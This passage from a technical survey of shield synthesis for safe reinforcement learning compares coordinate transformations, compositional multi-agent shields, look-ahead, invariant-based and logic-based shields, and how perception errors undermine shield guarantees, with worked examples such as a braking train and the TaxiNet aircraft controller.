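The satellite moves like the oscillator, but in each control period it can also increase or reduce its distance from the centre by 1%. It must avoid several round obstacles and stay within a distance of 2 from the centre. Polar coordinates turn the central obstacle into a straight strip, so the new shield no longer excludes the safe area around that obstacle. The other obstacles remain curved and still need small cells, which limits the saving to a factor of about six.

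For the bouncing ball, the new coordinate is the mechanical energy. With a mass of 1 kilogram, height p and velocity v, it is

E = 9.81 · p + v²/2.

The ball's energy E stays constant in free flight, and each bounce leaves between 72% and 94% of it. The ball can be hit only at a height of 4 metres or more, where E is at least 4 × 9.81 = 39.24. A ball with less energy can never rise high enough to be hit, so it will go dead. This limit is a parabola in the original coordinates, so a rectangular grid needs many small cells to follow it, but in the new coordinates it is a straight line aligned with the grid.

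Energy alone is not enough, because it does not determine whether the ball is high enough to hit. Brorholt and colleagues therefore added the velocity. When they used energy and height instead, every cell became unsafe. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, so the transformation is not injective: it maps different concrete states to the same point. The model must therefore allow for both directions at every step. In the model, a ball that has risen to 3.5 metres can turn around in mid-air, fall and bounce again, losing energy each time without ever coming within the player's reach.

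Dropping a variable is also non-injective, so here too a cell is safe only if every concrete state that maps into it is safe. The soundness theorem of Brorholt and colleagues is meant to cover all transformations, but its formula requires only that each point in the cell come from at least one safe state. If a transformation merges a safe state with an unsafe one, the merged point meets this requirement, and the shield may let the system enter the unsafe state. Requiring all the merged states to be safe repairs the theorem. The three case studies are not affected because their transformations are injective.

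In the first two case studies, Brorholt and colleagues knew from physics which quantity stays constant. They knew of no such quantity for cart-pole, so they derived a transformation from the failed search on the 20 × 20 grid. The cells that survived the first three rounds of that search formed a curved band. They fitted a cubic polynomial q(θ) to the middle of the band and replaced the angular velocity ω with ω − q(θ), which flattens the band. A grid of the same size then produced a shield. Brorholt and colleagues plan to develop this into a general method. The method requires a coarse grid on which the first few rounds show the right shape, and in more than two dimensions the engineer would have to fit a surface instead of a curve.

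The comparison is approximate, because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grids so that the plotted shields looked similar, and each shield in a pair allows some things the other doesn't. They also computed the transitions by sampling, so the soundness theorem does not strictly cover the shields they tested. The learning results suggest that the smaller models lost nothing important. In the satellite task, where the agent collects rewards by visiting target areas, agents that learned in the original coordinates scored 1.50 with the transformed shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.12 with none. The original shield probably lowered the score so much because it closed off the area around the centre.

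A change of coordinates reduces the number of intervals each variable needs, but it removes a variable only in special cases, such as the oscillator's angle.

### Separate shields for separate agents

In a line of cars, each car directly affects only its neighbours. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses this structure to compute a separate shield for each agent. Each shield's model contains only the variables that its agent observes, so the shield has to allow for every value of the remaining variables.

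They use a minimal example to show why the strict safety rule for dropped variables matters here. Suppose two agents each have a switch, neither can see the other's, and the only unsafe state is the one with both switches on. If a program labelled "on" as safe because one agent can safely have its switch on while the other's is off, both shields would allow "on" and the agents could reach the unsafe state together. Under the strict rule, "on" is unsafe for both agents, so neither may ever turn its switch on.

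The car platoon shows that a shield may not exist under the strict rule. Each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once per second, and its distance to the car in front must stay between 0 and 200 metres. The environment controls the front car. Each of the other cars observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. After a collision, both cars stop and no longer respond to their controllers. The second car from the back has no local shield because it can't stop the last car from running into it, and after that collision it can't keep its distance from the car in front.

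Assumptions solve this problem. The last car's shield relies on no other shield and guarantees that its car never hits the one in front. The shield of the second car from the back can then assume that no car will hit its own from behind, so the program removes those collisions from that shield's model. The third car's shield relies on the second's guarantee, and so on up the line. The proof follows the same order, because each assumption is a guarantee proved in an earlier step.

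Using a separate model for each car keeps the number of states in each model much smaller than in a joint model. If speeds take the 16 even values from −10 to 20 m/s and distances are whole metres, the model for one car has about 16² × 200 ≈ 51,000 states. A joint model of three cars has about 16³ × 200² ≈ 160 million states, and a joint model of ten cars has about 6 × 10³².

Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, a single local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a ten-car platoon could use copies of it.

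Brorholt and colleagues' second case study is a chemical plant with ten storage tanks that feed one another. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply the consumers may not run empty. One of these two cannot meet peak demand with its outside supplier alone, so its shield has to assume that the tanks feeding it still contain material. They therefore required that no tank run empty, which is stricter than the original specification. Synthesizing all the shields took less than a second in total.

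In both cases, the researchers chose the guarantees by hand. They describe finding suitable guarantees as an art and leave automatic methods to future work. A joint shield could also permit more actions than separate shields, because it can coordinate the agents at every step.

### When assumptions form a circle

Brorholt and colleagues require an order because circular assumptions can break the guarantee. Suppose two drones approach a gap wide enough for only one. Each shield must prevent a collision and assumes that the other does too. Computing the first shield removes every transition that violates this assumption, including the one where both drones enter the gap and collide, so entering appears safe. The second shield allows entering for the same reason, and the drones crash. Because each guarantee is conditional on the other, both shields can fail without violating either one.

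Given an ordering of the drones, the first drone's shield must guarantee something it can ensure alone, such as staying out of the gap. The second drone may then enter it.

Circular assumptions can be sound if a program checks all of them together. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent an obligation, such as "always keep your switch off", and call the list of obligations a contract. The program builds the product of the environment and one automaton per obligation. In each state of this product, it looks for a set of allowed actions for each agent. Every combination of these actions must keep all agents within their obligations and lead to another state where such sets exist. The program accepts a contract if such sets exist in the initial state and the obligations together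 imply the overall specification.

The program would reject letting both drones enter, because it checks that combination. It could accept a rule that lets one drone enter or wait and makes the other wait. In the two-switch example, the contract "the second switch stays off" lets the first agent use its switch, which matters if that choice earns the highest reward.

The agents need no communication at runtime if each can work out its allowed actions from what it observes. But the product contains the full state space of the environment, multiplied by the number of states of every automaton. For a ten-car platoon, the program would have to handle the joint model that Brorholt and colleagues avoid. The method makes shields less restrictive but does not remove the state explosion, and it has to repeat the check for every candidate contract. In the largest environments, the search considered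 up to 12,001 contracts and accepted up to 390. A learning algorithm then tries the accepted contracts during training and switches only between episodes, so that every episode stays safe.

In three of the six benchmarks, the specification allows no independent local shields. In one of these, a small grid, two agents must stand on plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, passes through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An independent shield would have to keep the runner away from the doors altogether, since the others might step off their plates. Under the contract, they must stay on the plates until the runner has reached the goal. Ordering the agents would have been enough here too, because the two agents can meet their obligations whatever the runner does. On benchmarks where independent shields exist, Adalat and colleagues found that teams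 with contracts earned more reward and approached the reward of a centrally controlled team with a shield.

### Splitting the model of a single agent

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent knows only through observations. A shield for a POMDP must base its decisions on the set of states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so smaller models are especially valuable.

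In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the state space into regions. In one example, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with five traps and can observe only whether it is in a trap, at the target or on an ordinary square. The full model has 65 states, so there are up to 3.7 × 10¹⁹ sets of states the agent might be in. They split the grid into four quadrants, each with its own shield. The model for each quadrant also includes the squares just outside it that the agent can reach in one step. If such a square contains a trap, it counts as unsafe. Otherwise, it counts as an endpoint that the agent never leaves in that model, and another quadrant's shield takes over from there. When the agent might be in more than one quadrant, it may take only actions that the shields for all those quadrants allow.

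Splitting was slower on the smallest grid, taking 2 seconds instead of 1. On a 10 × 10 grid, it reduced the time from 598 seconds to 55, and on a 16 × 16 grid from 6,314 to 1,504. On a 20 × 20 grid, the full model timed out, while the split version took 1,605 seconds. In another task, where the agent has to intercept a robot, the largest full model that finished had 9,690 states, and splitting raised this to 49,235.

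The state counts that Carr and colleagues report do not support their claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based approaches can. In the four tasks, the largest environment with a reported state count that they solved by splitting has at most about five times as many states as the largest they solved whole.

Their theorem also guarantees less than a classical shield does: no sequence of allowed actions leads to an unsafe state, but there may not always be an allowed action. The shields in a split POMDP can contradict one another because they all restrict the same agent, whereas each shield in the platoon restricts a different car. Suppose the agent could be on either of two squares, one on each side of a border between quadrants. The first quadrant's shield allows only "left", because every other move from its square may end in a trap,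 and the second quadrant's shield allows only "right", so no action satisfies both. A shield for the full model would have classified this pair of squares as lost and blocked the earlier actions that could lead to it.

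## Shields that do without a precomputed finite model

Refinement, better coordinates and decomposition all make the finite model smaller, but other methods never build one. Some examine at run time only the states the agent could reach soon, while others describe the safe states with a formula that covers infinitely many of them.

### Looking ahead in a simulator

The simplest replacement for a model is a program that imitates the environment and can return to a saved state. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) use only the emulator to shield agents that play Atari 2600 games. Even the console's 128 bytes of memory can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10³⁰⁸ different values, far too many to list in a table.

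Before each action, the shield runs the agent's policy H steps ahead in the emulator. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent takes its chosen action. Otherwise, the shield backtracks and tries other sequences to find the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin a safe sequence. With n actions there are up to n^H sequences. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so looking five steps ahead can take 18⁵ ≈ 1.9 million sequences, and looking ten steps ahead 3.6 trillion. The search usually ends much sooner because unsafe states are rare. The games are also deterministic once they have started, so the shield has only one outcome to check for each action in a given state. In an environment with chance events, it would have to follow every possible outcome.

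Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. They call a property shallow, such as not overheating the gun in Assault, if the agent could always have prevented a violation by acting differently at most ten frames earlier. With H = 5, the shield removed all violations of the shallow properties by agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and IQN. But the DQN agent failed in every run for 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and the IQN agent did so for 21. In Bowling, for instance, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins.

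A shield with a short look-ahead can miss a violation until it is too late to prevent it. Suppose a train travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and is 150 metres from a point it must not pass. It needs 20²/2 = 200 metres to stop, so it can no longer stop in time. A shield that checks only the next five seconds detects no violation, because the braking train covers only 87.5 metres in that time. Once the violation is less than five seconds away, no action can prevent it, and the shield of Giacobbe and colleagues defaults to the agent's preferred action.

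Look-ahead can guarantee permanent safety if every approved action leaves a way to reach a state that is safe forever, such as standing still. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, model predictive shielding, which allows an action only if a backup policy could still reach such a state within k steps. For the train, those k steps must cover at least the 20 seconds it needs to stop.

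All of this requires an emulator that behaves exactly like the environment. A learned model can replace the emulator, as in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* by He and Gonzalez Leon, but then the strict guarantee no longer holds.

### Analysing only the states within reach

Könighofer and colleagues' own method, online shielding, keeps the probabilities of a probabilistic shield but computes them during operation. It relies on the fact that many agents do not decide at every moment. A service robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the shield can use the travel time:

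1. When the agent enters a corridor, the shield works out where the other agents could be by the time it reaches the next crossing.
2. From each of these situations, it adds all states that the agents could reach within another h steps. The result is a small MDP.
3. A model checker computes the minimal probability of a collision for each corridor the agent could take next.
4. The shield blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one, by the same rule with the factor δ that Jansen and colleagues use.

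If another agent makes a choice in the meantime, the shield can repeat the computation with fewer possibilities.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. For horizons of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. The length of the snakes had little effect on computation time, although the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with it. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, because each crossing within reach multiplies the number of possible futures. For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite the six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed to compute a ten-step shield in advance for a similar game.

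This burden lasts as long as the agent operates, because training with a shield does not teach it to manage without one. In one experiment, an agent trained with the shield won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield on and 698 with it off. An agent trained and tested without a shield won 870. Penalizing the agent for each blocked action narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computation time, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield has not finished. That rules out systems such as cart-pole, where the pole keeps falling during the computation. Like the probabilistic shields computed in advance, online shielding sets no limit on the agent's overall risk. Heck and colleagues present an online construction that respects a fixed overall limit on risk. It extends the shield during operation, using the histories the agent encounters. But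 it still needs a known, finite MDP and the minimal risk in each of its states to start from.

### A formula in place of cells

A shield can also avoid listing states by using an inductive invariant, a condition on the state that meets three requirements:

1. No unsafe state satisfies it.
2. Every initial state satisfies it.
3. If a state satisfies it, then so does every state that can follow.

The system then stays safe forever, by the same induction as in the soundness proof for cells. The states that satisfy the condition serve as the winning region.

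Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train as their example. It has position x and speed v and must not pass the point e. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. The invariant is

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The left-hand side is the point where the train would come to rest if it braked from now on. The three requirements hold for the following reasons:

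1. The term v²/(2B) is never negative, so any state that satisfies the invariant also satisfies x ≤ e.
2. The train has to start in a state that satisfies the invariant. Standing still anywhere before e is enough.
3. Braking does not move the stopping point. In t seconds the train advances by vt − Bt²/2, and its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the same amount. Accelerating does move the stopping point forward, so the shield allows it only if the invariant would still hold after T seconds:

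x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

Take e = 1,000 metres, B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 1 second. At 20 m/s, the condition becomes

x + 20 + 0.25 + 210.125 ≤ 1,000,

so the train may accelerate up to x = 769.625. At 769 metres the shield allows acceleration, and at 770 it requires braking. The proof covers the time between decisions as well. During acceleration the stopping point only moves forward, so the end of the period is the worst moment, and the engineer needs no extra safety margin.

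These few lines cover every position and speed, and they stay the same length if the track gets longer. A grid with cells one metre long and 0.5 m/s wide would need 80,000 cells for one kilometre of track and speeds up to 40 m/s, and would only approximate the curved boundary. The invariant is exact here because a train that violates it cannot stop in time even with full braking. For most systems, an engineer finds an invariant that covers only part of the winning region.

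The proof depends on a sound model, just as the cells did. If the brakes actually deliver only 0.9 m/s², a train at 20 m/s needs 222 metres to stop, so one that begins to brake 200 metres before the limit overshoots it by 22 metres.

### Searching for an invariant

The train's invariant follows from school physics. For other systems, Zhu and colleagues, who considered finite abstractions impractical, search for one automatically. Proving an invariant for a large neural network is very hard, so they first synthesize a small program that imitates the network. For an inverted pendulum, the program is a single line that computes the control action as −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. They then look for a polynomial E such that

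- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s,
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s,
- E does not increase in any step the system takes under the program.

The condition E(s) ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant. The user sets the maximum degree of E, and a solver searches for the coefficients. If it finds none, the algorithm tries again with a smaller set of initial states. It repeats this until the programs it has found, each with its own invariant, together cover all initial states. A pendulum with a stricter angle limit needed three programs. The procedure is not guaranteed to terminate.

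At run time, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. The network keeps control if that state satisfies an invariant; otherwise, the program chooses the action.

This problem grows far more slowly than a grid as variables are added. A polynomial of degree 4 in n variables has (n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/24 coefficients, or 15 for two variables and 4,845 for sixteen. A sixteen-variable grid with 30 intervals per variable has about 4 × 10²³ cells. Synthesis took about 20 minutes for the line of eight cars, which has 16 variables. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps, the network alone failed 40 times, and the shield prevented all these failures with 1,080 interventions.

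On the largest benchmark, an oscillator with an attached filter and 18 variables, the shield intervened in about 1.9% of all decisions, and about a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary. It added 21% to the running time, compared with 2% to 10% on the other benchmarks.

The choice of degree decides whether a shield exists at all:

| Benchmark | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
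| Pendulum (2 variables) | none within 2 hours | 23 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Eight cars (16 variables) | 3 minutes | 9 minutes | none within 2 hours |

With sixteen variables, a polynomial of degree 8 has more than 700,000 coefficients. When the solver fails, the engineer can't tell whether the system is unsafe, the program is a poor choice or the degree is too low. If the state space were divided into cells, the engineer could at least run the optimistic search as a check.

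The proofs also cover only a simplified version of the motion, because Zhu and colleagues compute each step with Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during the step. For the train, this would omit AT²/2, so the shield would permit acceleration up to 25 centimetres too late. Their time step is 0.01 seconds, so their error is much smaller, but a strict proof would still have to bound it.

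### Turning numbers into true and false

Another method keeps the safety game but removes the numbers from it. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend linear temporal logic with comparisons between integers or real numbers. In their example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the agent answers with an integer y, subject to two rules:

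- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is at least 10, y must be at most x.

The rules contain three comparisons: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The value of x affects the game only by determining which combinations of true and false the agent can produce through its choice of y. If x is 10 or more, the agent can choose a y of at most 9, a y from 10 to x, or a y above x. If x is 9, the middle option disappears. If x is below 9, the agent can choose a y of at most x, a y above x but at most 9, or a y above 9. The environment's infinitely many choices of x therefore reduce to three moves, and an ordinary synthesis tool can solve the game.

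At run time, the shield determines which of the three cases applies and checks the agent's answer. Suppose x was 5 and is now 10, and the agent proposes 11. The first rule requires a value above 9 and the second allows at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10.

Rodríguez and colleagues reduce the original game to a finite one that has a winning strategy exactly when the original does. Losing the finite game therefore proves that no shield exists, which losing a game on a grid does not. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses how to explain such a result to the engineer.

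The growth now comes from the number of comparisons. With n comparisons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. Each move of the environment corresponds to a set of these combinations, and there are up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets, or 256 for three comparisons. Only three of the 256 can occur here, but the reduction has to establish that.

Each comparison also uses values from only one step, so the specification cannot state that the train's next position equals its current position plus the distance travelled. To shield the train, an engineer would have to write the condition for acceleration into the specification, and so would need to know the invariant beforehand.

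Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured the overhead of such a shield in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Without a shield, five trained agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. The shield reduced these to zero, with an overhead of 31 to 40 times. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions but had to check every one.

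To save time, Corsi and colleagues verify in advance where the neural network is safe by itself and run the shield only elsewhere. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 regions that might be unsafe. They had to merge these into fewer regions, because searching so many for the current state would have used up much of the time saved. The method thus brings back a partition of the state space, now used to determine when to run the shield.

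### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

When actions are continuous, replacing an unsafe action with a fixed backup often changes the action more than necessary. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) instead look for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

Their method computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. Builders of finite models compute such a set for each cell, but this method starts from the current state and keeps the action as a variable in the set's description. It represents the set as a polynomial zonotope, which extends an ordinary zonotope with products of the factors αᵢ and so can have curved edges. An optimization program can then search for an action that keeps the whole set clear of obstacles and differs as little as possible from the agent's choice.

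Suppose the train's acceleration can take any value between −1 and 0.5 m/s², and the agent selects 0.5 at 770 metres and 20 m/s. A shield with only two options would apply full braking, but projection would only reduce the acceleration to 0.48, the largest value the acceleration condition permits.

Kochdumper and colleagues designed the method for reach-avoid tasks, in which a system must reach a goal without entering forbidden areas. It can handle moving obstacles, and its guarantee accounts for disturbances and measurement errors. But during operation the controller has to solve a mixed-integer optimization problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and this can take exponential time in the worst case.

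### Proofs with adjustable bounds

A proof by hand may contain mistakes, so Feng and colleagues write theirs in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programs with differential equations, and a proof assistant checks every step. The shield consists of the conditions under which the proven controller permits each action, such as the condition for the train to accelerate.

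Their main contribution concerns numbers the engineer doesn't know in advance. Suppose the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded value and θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ₁ and φ is at most φ₁, full braking slows the train by at least θ₁B − φ₁, and this rate replaces B in the formula for stopping distance. With B = 1, θ₁ = 0.8 and φ₁ = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.7 m/s², so the shield reserves 286 metres for stopping from 20 m/s. If measurements later raise θ₁ to 0.95 and lower φ₁ to 0.05, it reserves only 222 metres.

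One proof covers all values of the bounds, so this shield, unlike the adaptive finite shield of Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, does not have to be synthesized again when the bounds change. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never make a safe state unsafe, because new information could otherwise leave the agent in a state that no longer counts as safe.

The framework can also handle an unknown function, such as the slope along the track. If the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most k per metre, the effect ten metres from a measurement is within 10k of the measured value. The bounds are therefore tight near places the train has measured and looser elsewhere.

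The bounds come from noisy measurements and may be wrong, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. The train example assumes normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation. Each new estimate carries some risk of error, and an agent can learn how to allocate the total risk it is allowed. Feng and colleagues demonstrate the framework on four case studies.

### Where the difficulty moves

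The number of variables is no longer the main obstacle for some systems, including the 16-variable line of cars, which is far too large for any uniform grid. A vehicle with simple equations and one obvious emergency manoeuvre needs neither a grid nor much computation.

The other methods have different requirements or limits. The computation for look-ahead grows with the number of steps instead of the number of variables, and it needs a simulator that covers everything the real system can do. A game console has such a simulator by construction, but a simulator of a physical robot is itself a model that someone has to validate. The computation for online shielding grows in the same way, and it also needs a model of how the other agents behave. Synthesis over comparisons handles infinite ranges of numbers, but whoever writes the specification has to describe how the system moves.

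Invariants come closest to the guarantee of a classical shield, but no algorithm can find them in every case. Zhu and colleagues' method depends on a well-chosen degree for the polynomial invariant. Feng and colleagues' method depends on an expert to supply the invariant and the proof, which they call a "minimal yet crucial" contribution. The expert's effort does not grow with the number of cells, but nobody can predict it from the number of variables.

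| Method | Model required | Largest system reported | Work at run time | How long safety holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead (Giacobbe and colleagues) | exact emulator | Atari games with 128 bytes of memory | simulates up to n^H action sequences | 5 steps in the tests, if a safe sequence exists |
| Online shielding (Könighofer and colleagues) | map and probabilities of other agents' moves | two-player Snake | builds and solves a small MDP for each decision | limits risk over h steps, relative to the safest action |
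| Polynomial invariants (Zhu and colleagues) | equations of motion and a degree for the polynomial | 18 variables | predicts one step and evaluates a polynomial; 2% to 21% overhead | for ever, in the time-stepped model |
| Synthesis over comparisons (Rodríguez and colleagues) | specification with numerical comparisons | robot navigation, in the tests of Corsi and colleagues | checks every action; 31 to 40 times overhead in Particle World | for ever, for what the specification covers |
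| Action projection (Kochdumper and colleagues) | equations of motion, with limits on noise | several benchmarks, described as showing suitability for high dimensions | solves an optimization problem | throughout a reach-avoid task |
| Proofs with parameters (Feng and colleagues) | equations with bounded unknowns, an invariant and a checked proof | four case studies, including trains on unknown slopes | evaluates a formula and updates the bounds | with a probability, because the bounds are estimates |

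## From sensor data to abstract states

The soundness proof for cells assumes that the shield looks up the cell containing the system's true state. A float gauge in a water tank may measure that state almost exactly. A drone or a self-driving car usually has only camera images or laser scans, and a neural network has to estimate the state from them.

### The chain from state to action

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe such a system with four equations, for sensing, perception, control and dynamics. With a shield that looks up actions by cell, the chain has five links:

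| Link | What it does | Does the soundness theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | turns the true state s and conditions such as light and weather into an observation o | no |
| Perception | turns o into an estimated state ŝ | no |
| Abstraction | assigns ŝ to a cell | only if s lies in the same cell |
| Shield | lists the allowed actions for that cell | yes |
| Dynamics | turns s and the chosen action into the next state | yes, if the model is sound |

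Suppose a neural network reads the hot-water tank's gauge from a camera image and outputs 93 litres when the level is 94. The shield then allows the agent to open the valve, which is unsafe at 94 litres. The model includes every transition and the game was solved correctly, but the shield looked up the wrong cell.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, define the condition that rules this out. Perception is perfect if, for every state s and every observation the sensor can produce in s, the perception function returns s. (For a shield on cells, returning any state in the same cell is enough.) Under this condition, they prove a bound for shields that limit the risk of each action to λ. Over n steps, the probability of a violation is at most

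1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

provided that the initial state is safe and the shield never runs out of allowed actions. For λ = 1% and 20 steps, the bound is about 18%. It says nothing about a system whose network sometimes misreads the state.

The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision" but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

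### Why a grid cannot start from pixels

An engineer might try to avoid the estimate by dividing the images themselves into cells. A greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, a common input size for agents that learn video games, has 7,056 pixels. With 256 levels of grey per pixel, the number of possible images is

256^7,056 ≈ 10^16,992.

Coarser cells do not help, because a grid that only distinguished dark pixels from light ones would still have 2^7,056 ≈ 10^2,124 cells. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses runway images of only 8 × 16 pixels, and even these would need 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^38 cells. A tool that can handle a billion states would reach its limit at about 30 pixels.

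Almost all of these images are random noise that no camera would record, so the relevant set is far smaller. A decision diagram might store that set compactly, but someone would first have to define it.

### No definition of a correct answer

For physical states, "an obstacle within five metres" is a simple formula, distance ≤ 5 m. No such formula exists for the pixels of an image, because the obstacle may be a pedestrian, a parked lorry or a glass door, in sun or rain, and may fill the image or only a corner of it. Engineers cannot write the rule down, so they use a neural network.

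A proof of correct perception would have to show that, for every state s and every image the camera can record in s, the network's estimate lies in the same cell as s. Such a proof requires a description of all those images. Katz and colleagues point out that engineers can easily give a range for each state variable, but they would have to define every image that looks like a runway to specify the plausible inputs for a taxiing aircraft. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise finds no established method for modelling the range of images a system might encounter. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, say the relationship between state and sensor data is extremely difficult to model directly because it depends on environmental conditions.

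### States that look the same

Perception can also fail because an image lacks the information needed to identify the state. A single photograph does not show how fast a car is moving, and in thick fog every position produces the same grey image. If two states in different cells produce the same image, any function that assigns each image to one cell will be wrong for at least one of them, regardless of the network's size or training data.

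Refinement cannot help either. For the drone that could fly only west or east between two buildings, splitting the cell that covered the gap gave a safe action in each half. But if the camera records the same image in both halves, the shield cannot determine which half the drone is in. Neither action is safe in both halves, so the drone cannot carry out the refined model's winning strategy.

The engineer could instead merge states that look the same into one cell. This keeps the shield sound but leaves no safe action in the gap. The alternative is to add another sensor or use the system's past observations and actions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) mentions the issue in a footnote, which assumes that the relevant state can be recovered from the image.

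### Proofs about sets of images

Tools for verifying neural networks can prove that every input in a given region leads to an acceptable output. According to Katz and colleagues, most researchers study robustness instead because realistic images are hard to specify. A robustness proof shows that small changes to the pixels of one image cannot change the output by more than a certain amount.

If each pixel of an 84 × 84 image may change by one level of grey in either direction, such a proof covers 3^7,056 ≈ 10^3,366 images, but they all look like the original. If the sun comes out and every pixel becomes 20 levels brighter, the new image is outside the region. Katz and colleagues give lighting and skid marks as examples of variation this approach misses. The proof also shows only that the network's answer stays nearly the same, so whether the answer is right depends on the label someone gave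 the original image.

A second approach models the sensor geometrically. If a laser beam meets a flat wall d metres away at an angle θ from the perpendicular, the sensor should measure d / cos θ. With such formulas, a verification tool can check the network for every position in a room. The result holds as long as the real room contains only the modelled shapes and materials, so a glass wall could invalidate it. Katz and colleagues object that complicated scenes often have no exact mapping from state to sensor data. Peper and colleagues add that detailed models of particular aircraft cameras and racing-car laser scanners do not generalize to real-world systems.

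Katz and colleagues replace the geometric model with a learned one. Their controller steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s, using images from a camera on the wing. They verify it in four steps:

1. They train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator's input consists of the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of the dashed centre line is visible.
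2. They connect the generator to the controller. The combined network takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels and leads to a steering angle.
3. They divide positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted values of the extra numbers.
4. They compute each cell's possible successors from these bounds and search for cells from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

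The analysis proves that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

This guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues consider it unlikely that the generator can reproduce even its own training images exactly, so the proof may not strictly cover any image that a camera records. They therefore measure how well the generator imitates its 10,000 training images by finding how far each one is from the nearest generated image. All of these training images came from a flight simulator and show the same 200-metre stretch of runway. They leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

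The result also depends on which images are included. After their first verification attempts, Katz and colleagues found that the generator often produced flawed images when the extra numbers were near their limits of −1 and 1. They restricted both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations. According to their distance measure, this hardly reduced the generator's quality, but the proof no longer covers the excluded images.

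### Measured error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid modeling images by replacing the camera and the network with a table of how often the network reports each state for each true state. These frequencies come from a confusion matrix, a table of counts that machine-learning engineers routinely use to evaluate classifiers.

Their case study is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. From an image of 360 × 200 pixels, it estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the distance into five classes and the heading into three, which gives 15 abstract states. For the heading, 11,108 test images produced these counts:

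| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A model checker can combine these error rates with a simple model of the plane and its controller. Suppose the plane has just returned to the centre line from the left, so it is still heading right. In the model, another right turn would take its heading beyond the permitted 35 degrees. The network correctly reports that the plane is on the centre line with a probability of 84.2%, and wrongly reports that it is heading left with a probability of 10.7%. The controller would respond to this combination by turning right. Its probability is

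0.842 × 0.107 ≈ 9.0%,

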